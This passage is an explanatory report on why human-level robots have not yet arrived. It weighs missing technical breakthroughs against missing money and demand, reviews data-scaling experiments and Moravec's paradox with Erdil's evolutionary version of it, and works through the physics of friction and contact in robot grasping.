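# Human-Level Robotics: What Holds It Back and How Its Arrival Is Forecast

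## What human-level robotics means and why its delay has two explanations

Human-level robotics means robots that can do, unaided, nearly all the physical tasks an ordinary adult can do, at comparable reliability, speed and cost. No such robots exist, though videos of humanoids (robots with a head, two arms and two legs) can make them seem close. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 2026, the humanoid Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University, who reports that time in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), adds that no robot can yet reliably do a whole load of laundry, from sorting and washing to hanging, folding and ironing.

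Builders of humanoids describe the same mismatch. Atlas, a humanoid from the American company Boston Dynamics, can breakdance. But when Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) asked whether a flagship humanoid could manage any staircase or doorway, Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics answered "Not reliably", and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, did not think the problem was totally solved. Everyday tasks are harder partly because objects such as shirts change shape when handled, while a running track stays the same and a dancer touches only the floor.

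### What counts as human-level

Factories have used computer-controlled arms for about sixty years (Rodney Brooks, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*). Most end in suction cups or in two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. They work well because engineers arrange the work around them, so that each part arrives at the position set in the program. Each new job requires new engineering. A general-purpose robot can do many different tasks in many places without being re-engineered for each. Human-level robots would have to be general-purpose, but a general-purpose robot could still be too slow, clumsy or expensive to count as human-level.

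The word "unaided" rules out teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. Companies use teleoperation to collect training data and to take over when a robot fails. It is also common at public shows. In *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026), Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense told Dunya News that most humanoids on display are either teleoperated or follow very specific paths.

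The definition also doesn't require a human shape. The case for humanoids is that people built homes and workplaces for human bodies, so one machine with such a body could do millions of jobs. Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin accepts that as a long-term goal but told AIhub (2026) that humanoids are rarely the right choice today, since a wheeled base is stable and far simpler to control. In the same conversation, Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol suggested that several specialised robots working together might match a person's range, which would satisfy the definition.

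### How a robot works

A robot works in a cycle. Sensors take measurements, a computer uses them to estimate what is where and choose a movement, motors carry it out, and the sensors measure again so that the next movement can correct the last. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of picking up a glass. An AI system may describe the act perfectly and still be unable to estimate the glass's weight, grip it stably, detect when it starts to slip and adjust the force in time.

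Perception is estimating which objects are present and what state they are in, using cameras, joint angles and sometimes touch. Manipulation is changing the state of objects by touching them, as in grasping, inserting, folding and using tools. Dexterity is skill in manipulation, especially with fingers and with small, soft or fragile objects.

Engineers used to hand-write the rules that turn measurements into movements, using equations that describe the robot's body. Neural networks now learn many of these rules. For walking and running, the usual method is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error repeated vast numbers of times in a simulator. For hands, it is more often imitation learning, in which people record demonstrations and a network learns to reproduce the recorded actions. A robot foundation model is a neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to control robots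 in many tasks. The dominant kind in current work, the vision-language-action model (VLA), turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements.

A general-purpose robot most needs transfer, which is success on objects, places or tasks that were not in its training data. Imitation has a known weakness here, because a small early error puts the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, its next action is worse, and the errors compound. *Physical AI* cites a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell showing that if the network errs with probability ε in the situations its demonstrator met, the loss in performance over a task of T steps can grow as T²ε. Doubling the length of a task can therefore quadruple the loss. Skills also transfer badly between machines. For example, a humanoid reaching across a table has to shift its hips and feet to stay upright, whereas a fixed arm can make the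 same reach without having to balance.

### The breakthrough explanation and the incentive explanation

According to the breakthrough explanation, robots are late because necessary technical problems are unsolved, so more money alone would not have delivered them. Brooks puts the case bluntly. Investors are spending hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions, on training humanoids, and he expects none of it to produce dexterity, because the training consists largely of videos of human movement and a video records neither touch nor force. He also appeals to the record. Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled hand stacking blocks at MIT in 1961. Researchers have since built many hands with jointed fingers, and by Brooks's account none has been robust, strong and durable enough for real industrial work. (Brooks has a stake in the matter, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots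 and has had to defend them to investors who prefer legs.)

Others who hold this view think a different idea is missing. Frank Park, who wrote the textbook *Modern Robotics*, told Quanta Magazine that the VLA approach is "doomed to fail" and wants methods that make force and acceleration learnable from the ground up. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said at Davos in January 2026 that no company building humanoids has any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising an MIT Technology Review article.

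The incentive explanation is that robots are late because they attracted too little money, talent or demand, and that known methods would be enough if somebody paid for them. One contributor to *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, a thread on a forum for robot developers, blames slow progress on the small number of people doing the work. Another says that keeping even one humanoid in repair is expensive, and a football team needs eleven. The same contributor admits to having no good data on whether robotics is underfunded. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* makes a related argument, that the old maxim that tasks easy for people are hard for machines reflects what AI researchers thought worth working on. Robots also have few buyers as long as people will do the same job better for less money.

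The two explanations lead to different expectations about events that have happened, or are happening now.

| Event | If necessary problems are unsolved | If money and demand were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Funding surges | Scores improve on tasks already within reach. Delicate contact and unfamiliar objects stay hard until a new method appears. | After a lag for building robots and collecting data, existing methods succeed at more and more kinds of task. |
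| Labour becomes scarce | Employers buy robots for jobs that robots could already do. Elsewhere they raise wages, redesign the work or leave it undone. | Robots appear first where workers are dearest, including in kinds of work that no robot did before. |
| Hardware becomes cheap | Buyers are mostly laboratories, entertainers and teleoperators. | Many more groups experiment, and useful autonomous work spreads as prices fall. |

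None of these tests fully separates the two explanations. A breakthrough may attract investors by making success look likely, so money and progress can rise together even when the money did not cause the progress. Funding also pays the researchers who have new ideas, so even progress it does cause may depend on those ideas. A better test is whether the robots that eventually succeed rely on methods that existed before the money came.

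Recent progress in robot walking depended on both a technical advance in motors and a fall in their price. Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine that people had tried reinforcement learning on robots long before it worked, but robots with conventional motors broke. The springier electric motors that Kim pioneered got around this problem, and over the following decade they became cheap and widely available. The causes of delay may be different for robot hands.

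Teleoperation offers a partial test of whether today's robot bodies are the obstacle. Russ Tedrake, also of MIT, argues that current hardware is "incredibly capable" when a human brain controls it from a distance, which would mean that the missing part is learned control. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* likewise blames a lack of physical intuition rather than hardware. The argument is good for tasks like folding towels, where a grip that only opens and closes is enough. It is weaker for tasks that depend on touch. Brooks notes that teleoperators receive little or no touch and force feedback, so their performance can't show what the same hands would do with it.

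### When money can buy the missing data

If robots lack training data, that could support either the incentive or the breakthrough explanation. The incentive explanation fits if known methods improve steadily as data grow, because money could then fix the shortage, but if those methods level off, progress needs new ideas, which fits the breakthrough explanation.

Robot training data is clearly scarce. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model, whereas the largest teleoperated robot dataset then reported held about one year of experience. At that rate, a comparable robot dataset would take 100,000 years to collect, but collection has sped up. *Physical AI* reports that the company Generalist AI has since trained on more than 270,000 hours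 of real manipulation. That is about 31 years of continuous activity, which narrows the gap to a factor of roughly 3,000. Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models did. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates that getting a large part of the way to enough data would cost about a billion dollars, and suggests that Tesla or the humanoid maker Figure could potentially afford it.

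Two experiments support the view that money would help. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on head-camera videos of people using their hands, then fine-tuned it on a robot with 22-jointed hands. The robot's average task score was 0.30 after 1,000 hours of video and rose with every increase up to 20,000 hours. The model's error in predicting hand movements fell by about the same amount with each doubling of the data. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), the average score rose from 0.28 without pre-training to 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million.

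Steady improvement from more data can still be unaffordable. In the second experiment, increasing the number of demonstrations tenfold, from 100,000 to a million, cut the distance from a perfect score by only a fifth, from 0.53 to 0.42. At that rate, a score of 0.9 would require about a million times as many demonstrations as the larger set. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, and better methods or more varied data could reduce the number needed, but a billion dollars would not pay for that many demonstrations at anything near present costs.

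Precision work gives the opposing case. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to push a square peg into a square hole at varying clearances. The number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate fitted the formula log N = m/(P − c) + n, where P is the clearance, m and n are fitted constants, and c is a limit that the system cannot pass. As P approaches c, N grows without bound. The paper's fitted constants agree with one another if the logarithm is base 2. By the formula, 90% success then takes two or three thousand demonstrations at a clearance of 10 millimetres and more than twenty million at 4 millimetres. The larger figure is an extrapolation, far above the number of demonstrations the researchers used in training.

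But the limit changed when the researchers changed the system. It was 2.35 millimetres with a camera on the robot's wrist and 3.85 without one, and it fell to 1.27 when the demonstrations went straight into the hole, without hesitant corrections. So a plateau does not by itself prove that science is missing, because sometimes the remedy is a camera, which is easy to buy. Touch sensors could be a similar remedy only if someone can make them sensitive and durable enough, which is an engineering question.

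Roboticists remain split over whether "data will solve robotics and automation", a question six of them formally debated at a 2025 conference (MIT CSAIL, *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*). Tedrake favours large-scale data collection. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, thinks that even an internet-sized set of recorded movements would very likely leave more work to do. Goldberg expects data to succeed eventually but asks how long that will take. He proposes starting with robots that are already commercially useful at narrow jobs, using conventional engineering where learning is unreliable, and saving the data they record. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years this way by sorting parcels. Paying customers fund this data collection, but a robot learns little about handling shirts from data on parcels.

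### Three dates that forecasts merge

"When will robots reach human level?" can refer to three different events. One is the first demonstration, when a robot does a task for the first time. Another is a reliable product, when customers can buy a robot that does the task day after day at an acceptable price. The third is wide use, when such robots do a large share of the work. The definition of human-level robotics fits the reliable product best, because it requires reliability, speed and cost comparable to a human's.

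Public predictions about humanoid robots mix different milestones. *Media Monitor* lists three together: Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said that humanoids would match human-level ability in 2026, Elon Musk said that Tesla's humanoid could be on public sale by the end of 2027, and the bank Morgan Stanley projected nearly a billion humanoids by 2050. The first concerns ability, the second public sale and the third wide use, so one could come true while the others fail.

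The intervals between the dates can be long. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) warns that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot do. The success rate, the share of attempts completed without failure, is more useful, but only when reported with the task, the conditions and the number of attempts. Even a high success rate on each step can mislead, because the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. If a chore has twenty steps and a robot succeeds at each 99% of the time but cannot recover from mistakes, it finishes the chore 82% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 98% of the time. Reliable robots must then be made affordable and produced in large numbers. In *Physical AI*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the gap between impressive controlled demonstrations and millions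 of affordable, independent robots "enormous".

A forecast therefore needs resolution criteria, which are written conditions for judging whether it came true. Without them, readers can disagree about whether a single video counts as success.

The delay may also have different causes at different milestones. A missing idea can hold up the first demonstration, while weak demand and high prices are more likely to hold up wide use. Different kinds of evidence also help with different questions. Arguments from evolution and computation can suggest which abilities should be hard for machines, but not when machines will acquire them. Engineering analysis can find physical limits, and laboratory experiments can show whether known methods keep improving with data. Tests by outsiders are useful because the developer does not choose the conditions. Robots at work provide evidence of reliability and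 cost, but only for jobs that someone already thought worth automating. Economic history is the most direct evidence on the incentive explanation because it can show what happened when money arrived or labour became scarce. The record of past forecasts helps show how far to trust new ones. Surveys show what informed people expect, and timing models show which assumptions the forecast dates depend on.

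## The argument from evolution and computation

The best-known theoretical reason to expect human-level robots to arrive late comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox.

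Robotics laboratories had already found that seeing and handling objects was harder to program than reasoning. By 1965, programs could prove geometry theorems and solve calculus problems. When researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely, as Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot*. Two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon later played chess at the level of the world's top hundred players, but a person had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

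Moravec explained the contrast by evolution. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has kept improving the parts of the brain that do it.
2. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little time to improve it.
3. The longer selection has worked on a skill, the harder it is to reproduce in a machine.
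4. Perception and movement should therefore be harder to engineer than reasoning.

Moravec thought people overlook how hard it is to see and move because nearly everyone does both superbly. Reasoning looks hard because people are bad at it. William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits, but the result he published in 1873 was wrong after the 527th digit. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits.

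The third step is the weak one. Age shows how long selection has operated, not how intricate the result is. A good design may have evolved early, leaving little to improve.

### How much computing power a brain needs

Moravec also tried to measure how far behind machines were. He started with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood its circuits and robot vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the full derivation. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling edges or motion in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

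1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that gives 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain.

The figure for the retina comes from an actual comparison between nerve tissue and programs, but extending it to the whole brain assumes that the rest of the tissue does a similar amount of computing for its size. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how much the whole-brain estimate changed with the method. In the 1970s, Moravec counted switching operations and got about 1 trillion. In *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10 trillion. He got 100 trillion by scaling by volume, since neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina.

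Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about one thirtieth of the estimated power of a brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so the comparison adds little support for the estimate.

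A separate calculation gives better support. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) starts from the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each fires 1 to 100 times a second, and each firing is worth roughly one arithmetic operation, the brain performs between 100 trillion and 10,000 trillion operations a second. Moravec's last estimate is at the bottom of that range.

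Robots can now carry this much computing power. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, performs up to 2,070 trillion operations a second on 130 watts, about twenty times Moravec's figure. NVIDIA says it has up to 7.5 times the computing power of its predecessor, which implies that the older chip also exceeded 100 trillion. The comparison with Moravec's figure somewhat overstates the chips' power, because Thor's figure is a peak rate for four-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen different values, while Moravec was counting ordinary computer instructions.

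Thor meets Moravec's estimate for the brain's computing power but not for its memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each synapse, or 100 trillion bytes in all, and Thor has 128 billion, about 800 times less. A robot may not need a whole brain's memory to do housework, however.

Still, a lack of onboard computing speed no longer looks like a good explanation for clumsy robots. Chip designers seem to have reached a similar conclusion. DIGITIMES's *Humanoid robots expose the limits of chasing higher TOPS* (2026) reports that the industry is focusing less on trillions of operations per second and more on how efficiently perception, decisions and control work together within limits on power, cost and delay.

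### An early dispute over money and ideas

In the 1970s, Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec disagreed because he thought the computers were far too weak.

Moravec's history of the field attributes much of this to money. Between 1960 and 1990, general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold, but the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions a second, because budgets tightened and more groups shared them. Chess was an exception, since computer companies wanted the publicity and lent their best machines. Moravec also did not expect anyone to dedicate a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitating one person while millions of people were available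 more cheaply.

So some of the gap between chess programs and robots exists because chess programs ran on larger computers. That can't explain all of it, because in the early 1970s theorem provers and block-stacking robots ran on the same class of machine, and the robots were already far worse.

### Erdil's version

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks Moravec was partly right but that a skill's age alone can't explain how hard it is for machines. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil therefore proposes that a skill should be hard for machines to match if it is old and if doing it better also brought large gains in survival or reproduction throughout that time. He argues that communication doesn't meet the second condition, because being good at it brings little advantage when other members of the species are bad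 at it. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while the reasoning that separates humans from chimpanzees is too recent to meet the first.

He then divides performance into computation, data and algorithms. Leading AI systems use at least as much computation as a brain and far more data. If their algorithms were as efficient as the brain's, they would outperform people at every task. Where people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms, and Erdil expects this to be the case for abilities that have been under long and strong natural selection. AI can make up for worse algorithms with more data, so it should first match people at tasks that evolution did little to optimize them for and for which data is plentiful.

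This inference is less secure for robots than for chatbots. Robots have been trained on far less data than language models, so their clumsiness could come from too little data as well as from poor algorithms.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or less than a gigabyte of information, while recording the strength of every synapse would take about 100,000 gigabytes. Erdil concludes that the genome can't encode those strengths, so evolution must have shaped the brain's layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and a person learns the rest. At the rates above, the brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations in a billion seconds (about thirty years), which Erdil treats as its training budget.

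Some neuroscientists attribute more of an animal's ability to inheritance. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, points out that a colt walks within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. To test how much skill a small genome could carry, Zador and colleagues later used one small neural network to generate the connections of another 322 times its size (*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). The larger network read 94% of handwritten digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one. Encoding the human cortex would require far greater compression, because its connections would take 100,000 to a million times more information to specify than the genome holds.

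The disagreement matters for robots because, if animals inherit much of their skill, thirty years of human experience understates what it takes to learn to move from scratch. A robot would have to get what animals inherit from training or from its designers.

### The predicted order and the results of 2026

Erdil proposes a rough way to identify tasks for which human abilities have undergone little evolutionary optimisation. Strong selection for an ability tends to leave people similarly good at it. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. A wide gap between typical and excellent performers with equal training therefore suggests that AI will take over the task sooner.

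On this basis he expected early automation of four kinds of work:

- the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels and music
- much of high-level management, though he thought people would keep the posts

Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be automated later because their work requires dexterity. Erdil doesn't think working in person is enough to protect a job. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person, but he sees little in their work that calls for complex movement.

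Two years later, results in mathematics and software fit the argument well. By late 2026, AI systems had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. They were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, but no robot could do a plumber's full day of work.

This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because language models were already writing code when Erdil made his list, and anyone extending the trend would have put software near the top. Moravec deserves more credit for his 1998 forecast, which pictured human abilities as a landscape slowly flooding as computers improved. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers did become good at theorem proving well before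 hand-eye coordination.

Evolutionary age predicts the order of physical skills less well. Animals walked and ran long before any of them had hands that could use tools, so by this argument legs should be harder to engineer than hands. Yet a humanoid has outrun Usain Bolt, while robot hands are still poor. Sprinting on a flat track is a small part of what legs do, though, and humanoids remain unreliable on unfamiliar stairs. Erdil could also reply that simulators give running robots almost unlimited practice. That is a reasonable answer, but it explains the order by data, so evolutionary age adds little to the explanation.

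Zador's version of the argument also suggested an order that AI did not follow. In 2019 he suggested that matching a mouse would be the hard part and that language and reason might be a small step after that. AI has since acquired language and mathematical abilities without first matching a mouse.

### The case against the paradox

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. A proper test would rate many tasks by how hard they are for people and for AI, then check whether tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI. Narayanan thinks this pattern only seems to exist because researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both or hard for both.

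| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, picking hit songs |

People will see a paradox if they look only at tasks that are easy for humans but hard for computers, such as football, or the reverse, such as web search. Programmers solve tasks that are easy for both every day, and nobody remarks on it. Tasks that are hard for both see so little progress that few serious researchers discuss them.

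A similar complaint predates *Mind Children*. In writing about the history of AI, Newell (1983), one of the field's founders, called it a "myth" that higher reasoning was easy to automate and animal-like abilities hard. He traced the idea to a split between two research communities. One worked on puzzles, games and theorems, and regarded the other's pattern-recognition tasks as intellectually trivial.

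Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks by following formal rules. Such programs worked in closed domains, where the rules are complete, but failed in open ones such as law or medicine. Reasoning there requires common sense, which is itself hard for machines according to the paradox. Narayanan speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, and that no system could learn it without the older abilities it depends on.

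The mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 counts against that speculation, since those systems had no bodies and no animal past, although they learned from the writings of people who had both. It counts much less against another of his suggestions, that AI improves fastest where it can check its own answers. A computer can verify a proof or run a program millions of times. It has no such test for a legal argument, and a robot has to either wait for each attempt to play out in the physical world or rely on a simulator. This second suggestion would also predict early success in mathematics and software, without any appeal to evolution.

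Narayanan's best example is computer vision. Seeing is among the oldest and most heavily selected animal abilities. People used to cite computer vision as a standard case of the paradox, but few do now, because machines became much better at recognising objects around 2012 and 2013. Most of the scientific ideas behind the advance dated from the 1980s, but training neural networks on graphics processors was new. Zador likewise describes modern networks as very similar to those of three decades earlier, and credits the progress to faster computers and large collections of labelled images. In 1991, Moravec had listed neural nets among the fads that produce a few showcase demonstrations and then stall on real problems.

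In vision, therefore, a known method overcame a supposedly deep obstacle. This resembles the incentive explanation for why robots are late, except that no realistic budget in 1990 could have bought the processors of 2012.

### How well Erdil's version holds up

This criticism only partly applies to Erdil's account. He thinks that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are related at a deeper level, and he never claims that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. Tic-tac-toe is consistent with his account because evolution never trained anyone for it. Vision is too, because his theory allows data to make up for inferior algorithms, and the internet supplied enormous numbers of images.

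His rule about gaps between performers is weaker. Some songwriters have many more hits than others, and some investors beat the market for years. Under the rule, picking hits and predicting prices should be among the first tasks automated, yet machines are bad at both. Large gaps can come from luck, or from problems that nobody can solve well. Erdil does say the rule is one signal among many.

The theory could also be used to explain any result after the fact. If AI masters an evolutionarily old skill early, a proponent can say that data was plentiful, or if AI masters it late, that selection had been strong. To guard against this, researchers would have to draw tasks at random, rate each for age, selection and available data, and only then look at how AI performs.

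In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) carried out a similar rating. Three AI models scored about 19,000 tasks from American jobs on the variation between performers, the available data, the brain's algorithmic advantage and the need for knowledge that is hard to put into words. Management, science and engineering came out as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least. Because the models followed written instructions based on Erdil's theory, their scores show what the theory implies but not that it is right.

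The argument still supports a modest claim about robots. People do physical work with bodies and brains that evolution has tuned for a very long time, and engineers who lack an equivalent must find better algorithms or much more data. This is a good reason to expect robotics to be difficult and not to infer from AI's success in mathematics that robots will follow at once.

### Why the argument gives no date

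There is no known way to convert the millions of years a skill took to evolve into the years of research needed to reproduce it. Computer vision was a research problem for about half a century before it improved suddenly in 2012, a date no theory of evolution would have predicted. Estimates of the computing power required look more useful for forecasting because they give a number that hardware can reach. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach his estimate in the 2020s, and he was about right on raw speed. But these estimates can only help forecast when a computer could run the right program, not how long people will take to write or train one.

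The argument also doesn't show how many ideas are missing. Eric Jang (2020), in *Software and Hardware for General Robots*, filmed himself opening a packet of dates. In 36 seconds he counted about 14 motor and cognitive skills, including adjusting his grip when it slipped and improvising with his thumb knuckles when the seal wouldn't open. Jang worked on robots at Google, where teams had needed two to three years to build a system that could grasp almost any object. If the other 13 skills each took as long and were developed one after another, this one task would take another 26 to 39 years of work.

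Jang himself doubted that the skills could be separated so cleanly, since he couldn't say where one grasp ended and the next began. A single network trained on the whole task might learn them together, much as learned vision replaced many hand-written detectors. Evolution doesn't settle the question, because selection could have produced either one very good way of learning to move or a large collection of separate tricks.

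## Engineering analysis of contact, touch and robot bodies

When Jang's grip slipped on the packet of dates, he had to correct both the position of his fingers and how hard they pressed. An arm moving through air only has to control position, which factory arms have done accurately for decades. Touching an object adds forces that depend on its surface, weight and stiffness, and a robot usually has only rough estimates of these properties.

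### What changes at the moment of contact

Contact forces start and stop abruptly. Suppose a finger is a distance d from a glass and presses on it with a force N at right angles to the surface. Tedrake (2024), in *Robotic Manipulation*, his MIT course notes, gives two basic rules: there is no force while a gap remains, and bodies that touch can push each other but never pull. *Introduction to Manipulation Notes* combines the two rules in one condition:

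d ≥ 0, N ≥ 0, and at least one of them is zero.

A robot finger that stops half a millimetre short of a glass has no grip, and one that goes half a millimetre too far may press much too hard, though neither error would matter if the finger were moving through the air.

Friction keeps a held object from sliding. The usual model, Coulomb friction, sets a limit on it:

T ≤ μN

Here T is the tangential force (along the surface), N is the normal force (at right angles to it), and μ is the friction coefficient, which depends on both surfaces. The forces that satisfy the condition point within a cone around the perpendicular, called the friction cone. Any force outside the cone makes the contact slide. With μ at 0.5, the cone extends about 27 degrees from the perpendicular. A camera can't measure μ, and water or grease will change it. The formula is also only approximate because, as Aljalbout, Xing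 and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, real friction varies with sliding speed.

A camera on a robot's head also cannot see where the fingers touch an object, because the hand is in the way. People can handle objects without seeing them. Brooks gives the example of reaching into the inner pocket of a bag, telling the objects there apart by feel and pulling out the right one.

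Soft objects add a different problem because their shape is hard to describe. Six numbers are enough to locate a rigid object such as a mug or a phone, three for its position and three for its orientation. Even a crude model of a shirt, a grid of 20 by 20 points with three coordinates each, takes 1,200 numbers, and every tug changes many of them. Programmers therefore can't list all the shapes a shirt might take and write a response to each.

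### How a small error drops a glass

Take a glass with a little water in it and a total mass of 0.3 kilograms. Gravity pulls it down with a force of 2.94 newtons. Two fingers press on opposite sides, each with normal force N, so friction can support at most 2μN. The glass stays in place if

2μN ≥ 2.94 newtons.

If the programmer assumes that μ is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 2.94 newtons. The programmer adds about a fifth for safety and sets the grip at 3.5 newtons. But the glass is damp, and μ is actually 0.4. Friction can then support only 2 × 0.4 × 3.5 = 2.8 newtons, which is less than the weight, so the glass starts to slide. If friction stays at that level, the glass slips five centimetres in a little under half a second.

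An error in position can have the same result. Many robots control where their fingers go rather than how hard they press, so the force depends on how far the soft fingertips compress. Suppose each fingertip pushes back with 2 newtons per millimetre. The robot gets its 3.5 newtons by aiming each fingertip 1.75 millimetres past the surface of the glass. If the glass is one millimetre narrower than expected, each side loses half a millimetre of compression and the force drops to 2.5 newtons, so even a dry glass slips. Stiffer fingertips make this worse. If they were ten times as stiff and the robot still aimed for 3.5 newtons, the same error would keep the fingers from touching the glass, and a glass one millimetre wider than expected would get 13.5 newtons from each side.

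Squeezing harder works for a sturdy tumbler but could crush an egg. At 7 newtons per finger, the grip on the glass would hold until μ fell to 0.21. Moving slowly also helps, because lifting the glass with an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared would raise the load from 2.94 to 3.84 newtons, too much for the original grip even when dry. Atlas dances quickly but handles car parts very slowly, which Quanta Magazine attributes partly to the need for slow, careful positioning.

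Engineers have had a better remedy, force control, for more than 40 years. They program an arm to behave as if it had a spring and shock absorber attached. In Kuindersma's example, a robot writes on a whiteboard with the spring soft toward the board, so that the pen doesn't get crushed, and stiff along it, so that the letters come out right. But he adds that the classical methods require detailed knowledge of the robot, the surroundings and the task. A factory can therefore pay to solve contact for one known job, but robots still lack a way to control force on objects that nobody has described to them.

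### Why simulation helps walking more than handling

Simulators never reproduce contact exactly. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) divides the responses to this problem into those that make the simulator more accurate and those that train the controller to tolerate its errors.

Training for tolerance has worked very well for legs. In *TWIST*, Ze, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a controller that makes the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid 1.3 metres tall, copy a human operator's movements. During training they varied the friction coefficient from 0.1 to 2.0, the body's mass by up to 3 kilograms either way and the motor strength by 20%, and they pushed the robot at random. A controller that keeps the robot upright through all this will probably cope with a real floor, whose friction lies within that range. It doesn't need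 the exact value, and if a foot slips a little, the robot can recover on the next step.

Holding the glass over the same range of friction is much harder. Each finger must press with 14.7 newtons when μ is 0.1, but only 0.7 newtons when μ is 2.0. No fixed grip is both secure at low friction and gentle at high friction, so the robot has to find out how slippery the glass is during the grasp.

Simulated contact is also less accurate for hands than for feet. A foot usually meets one hard surface, whereas fingers meet many materials at several points at once. To save computing time, most simulators replace the patch where two bodies touch with a few points. Tedrake shows that these points can jump as the bodies move, a common reason simulated objects suddenly fly apart. A network can also learn a grasp that exploits such errors and so works only in the simulator. Training with cameras is harder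 still. *TDC* (2026) calls it intractable to vary both the images and the physics widely enough, and notes that most researchers who vary the physics therefore leave cameras out.

The gap is narrowing, though. In *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), engineers at the Chinese company ByteDance trained a five-fingered hand with 12 driven joints entirely in simulation. To simulate touch quickly, they calculated only the distances between the object and an array of virtual touch points. They also estimated the force at each joint from the motor's current and varied the motors' imperfections during training. Without further training, the real hand gripped objects with whatever force the engineers specified and rotated objects between its fingers. These two skills are far from enough for housework, but the engineers achieved them mostly by adapting what had worked for legs, which is some evidence that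 handling objects doesn't need an entirely different approach.

### Brooks's argument about touch

In September 2025, Brooks published his case against training humanoids on video. Investors hope to repeat the successes of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which all learned from enormous collections of data. Brooks argues that in each case engineers had first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech recognition, for instance, relied on signal processing from the telephone industry, which had already worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has developed a comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch, so he doesn't expect more hours of video to help.

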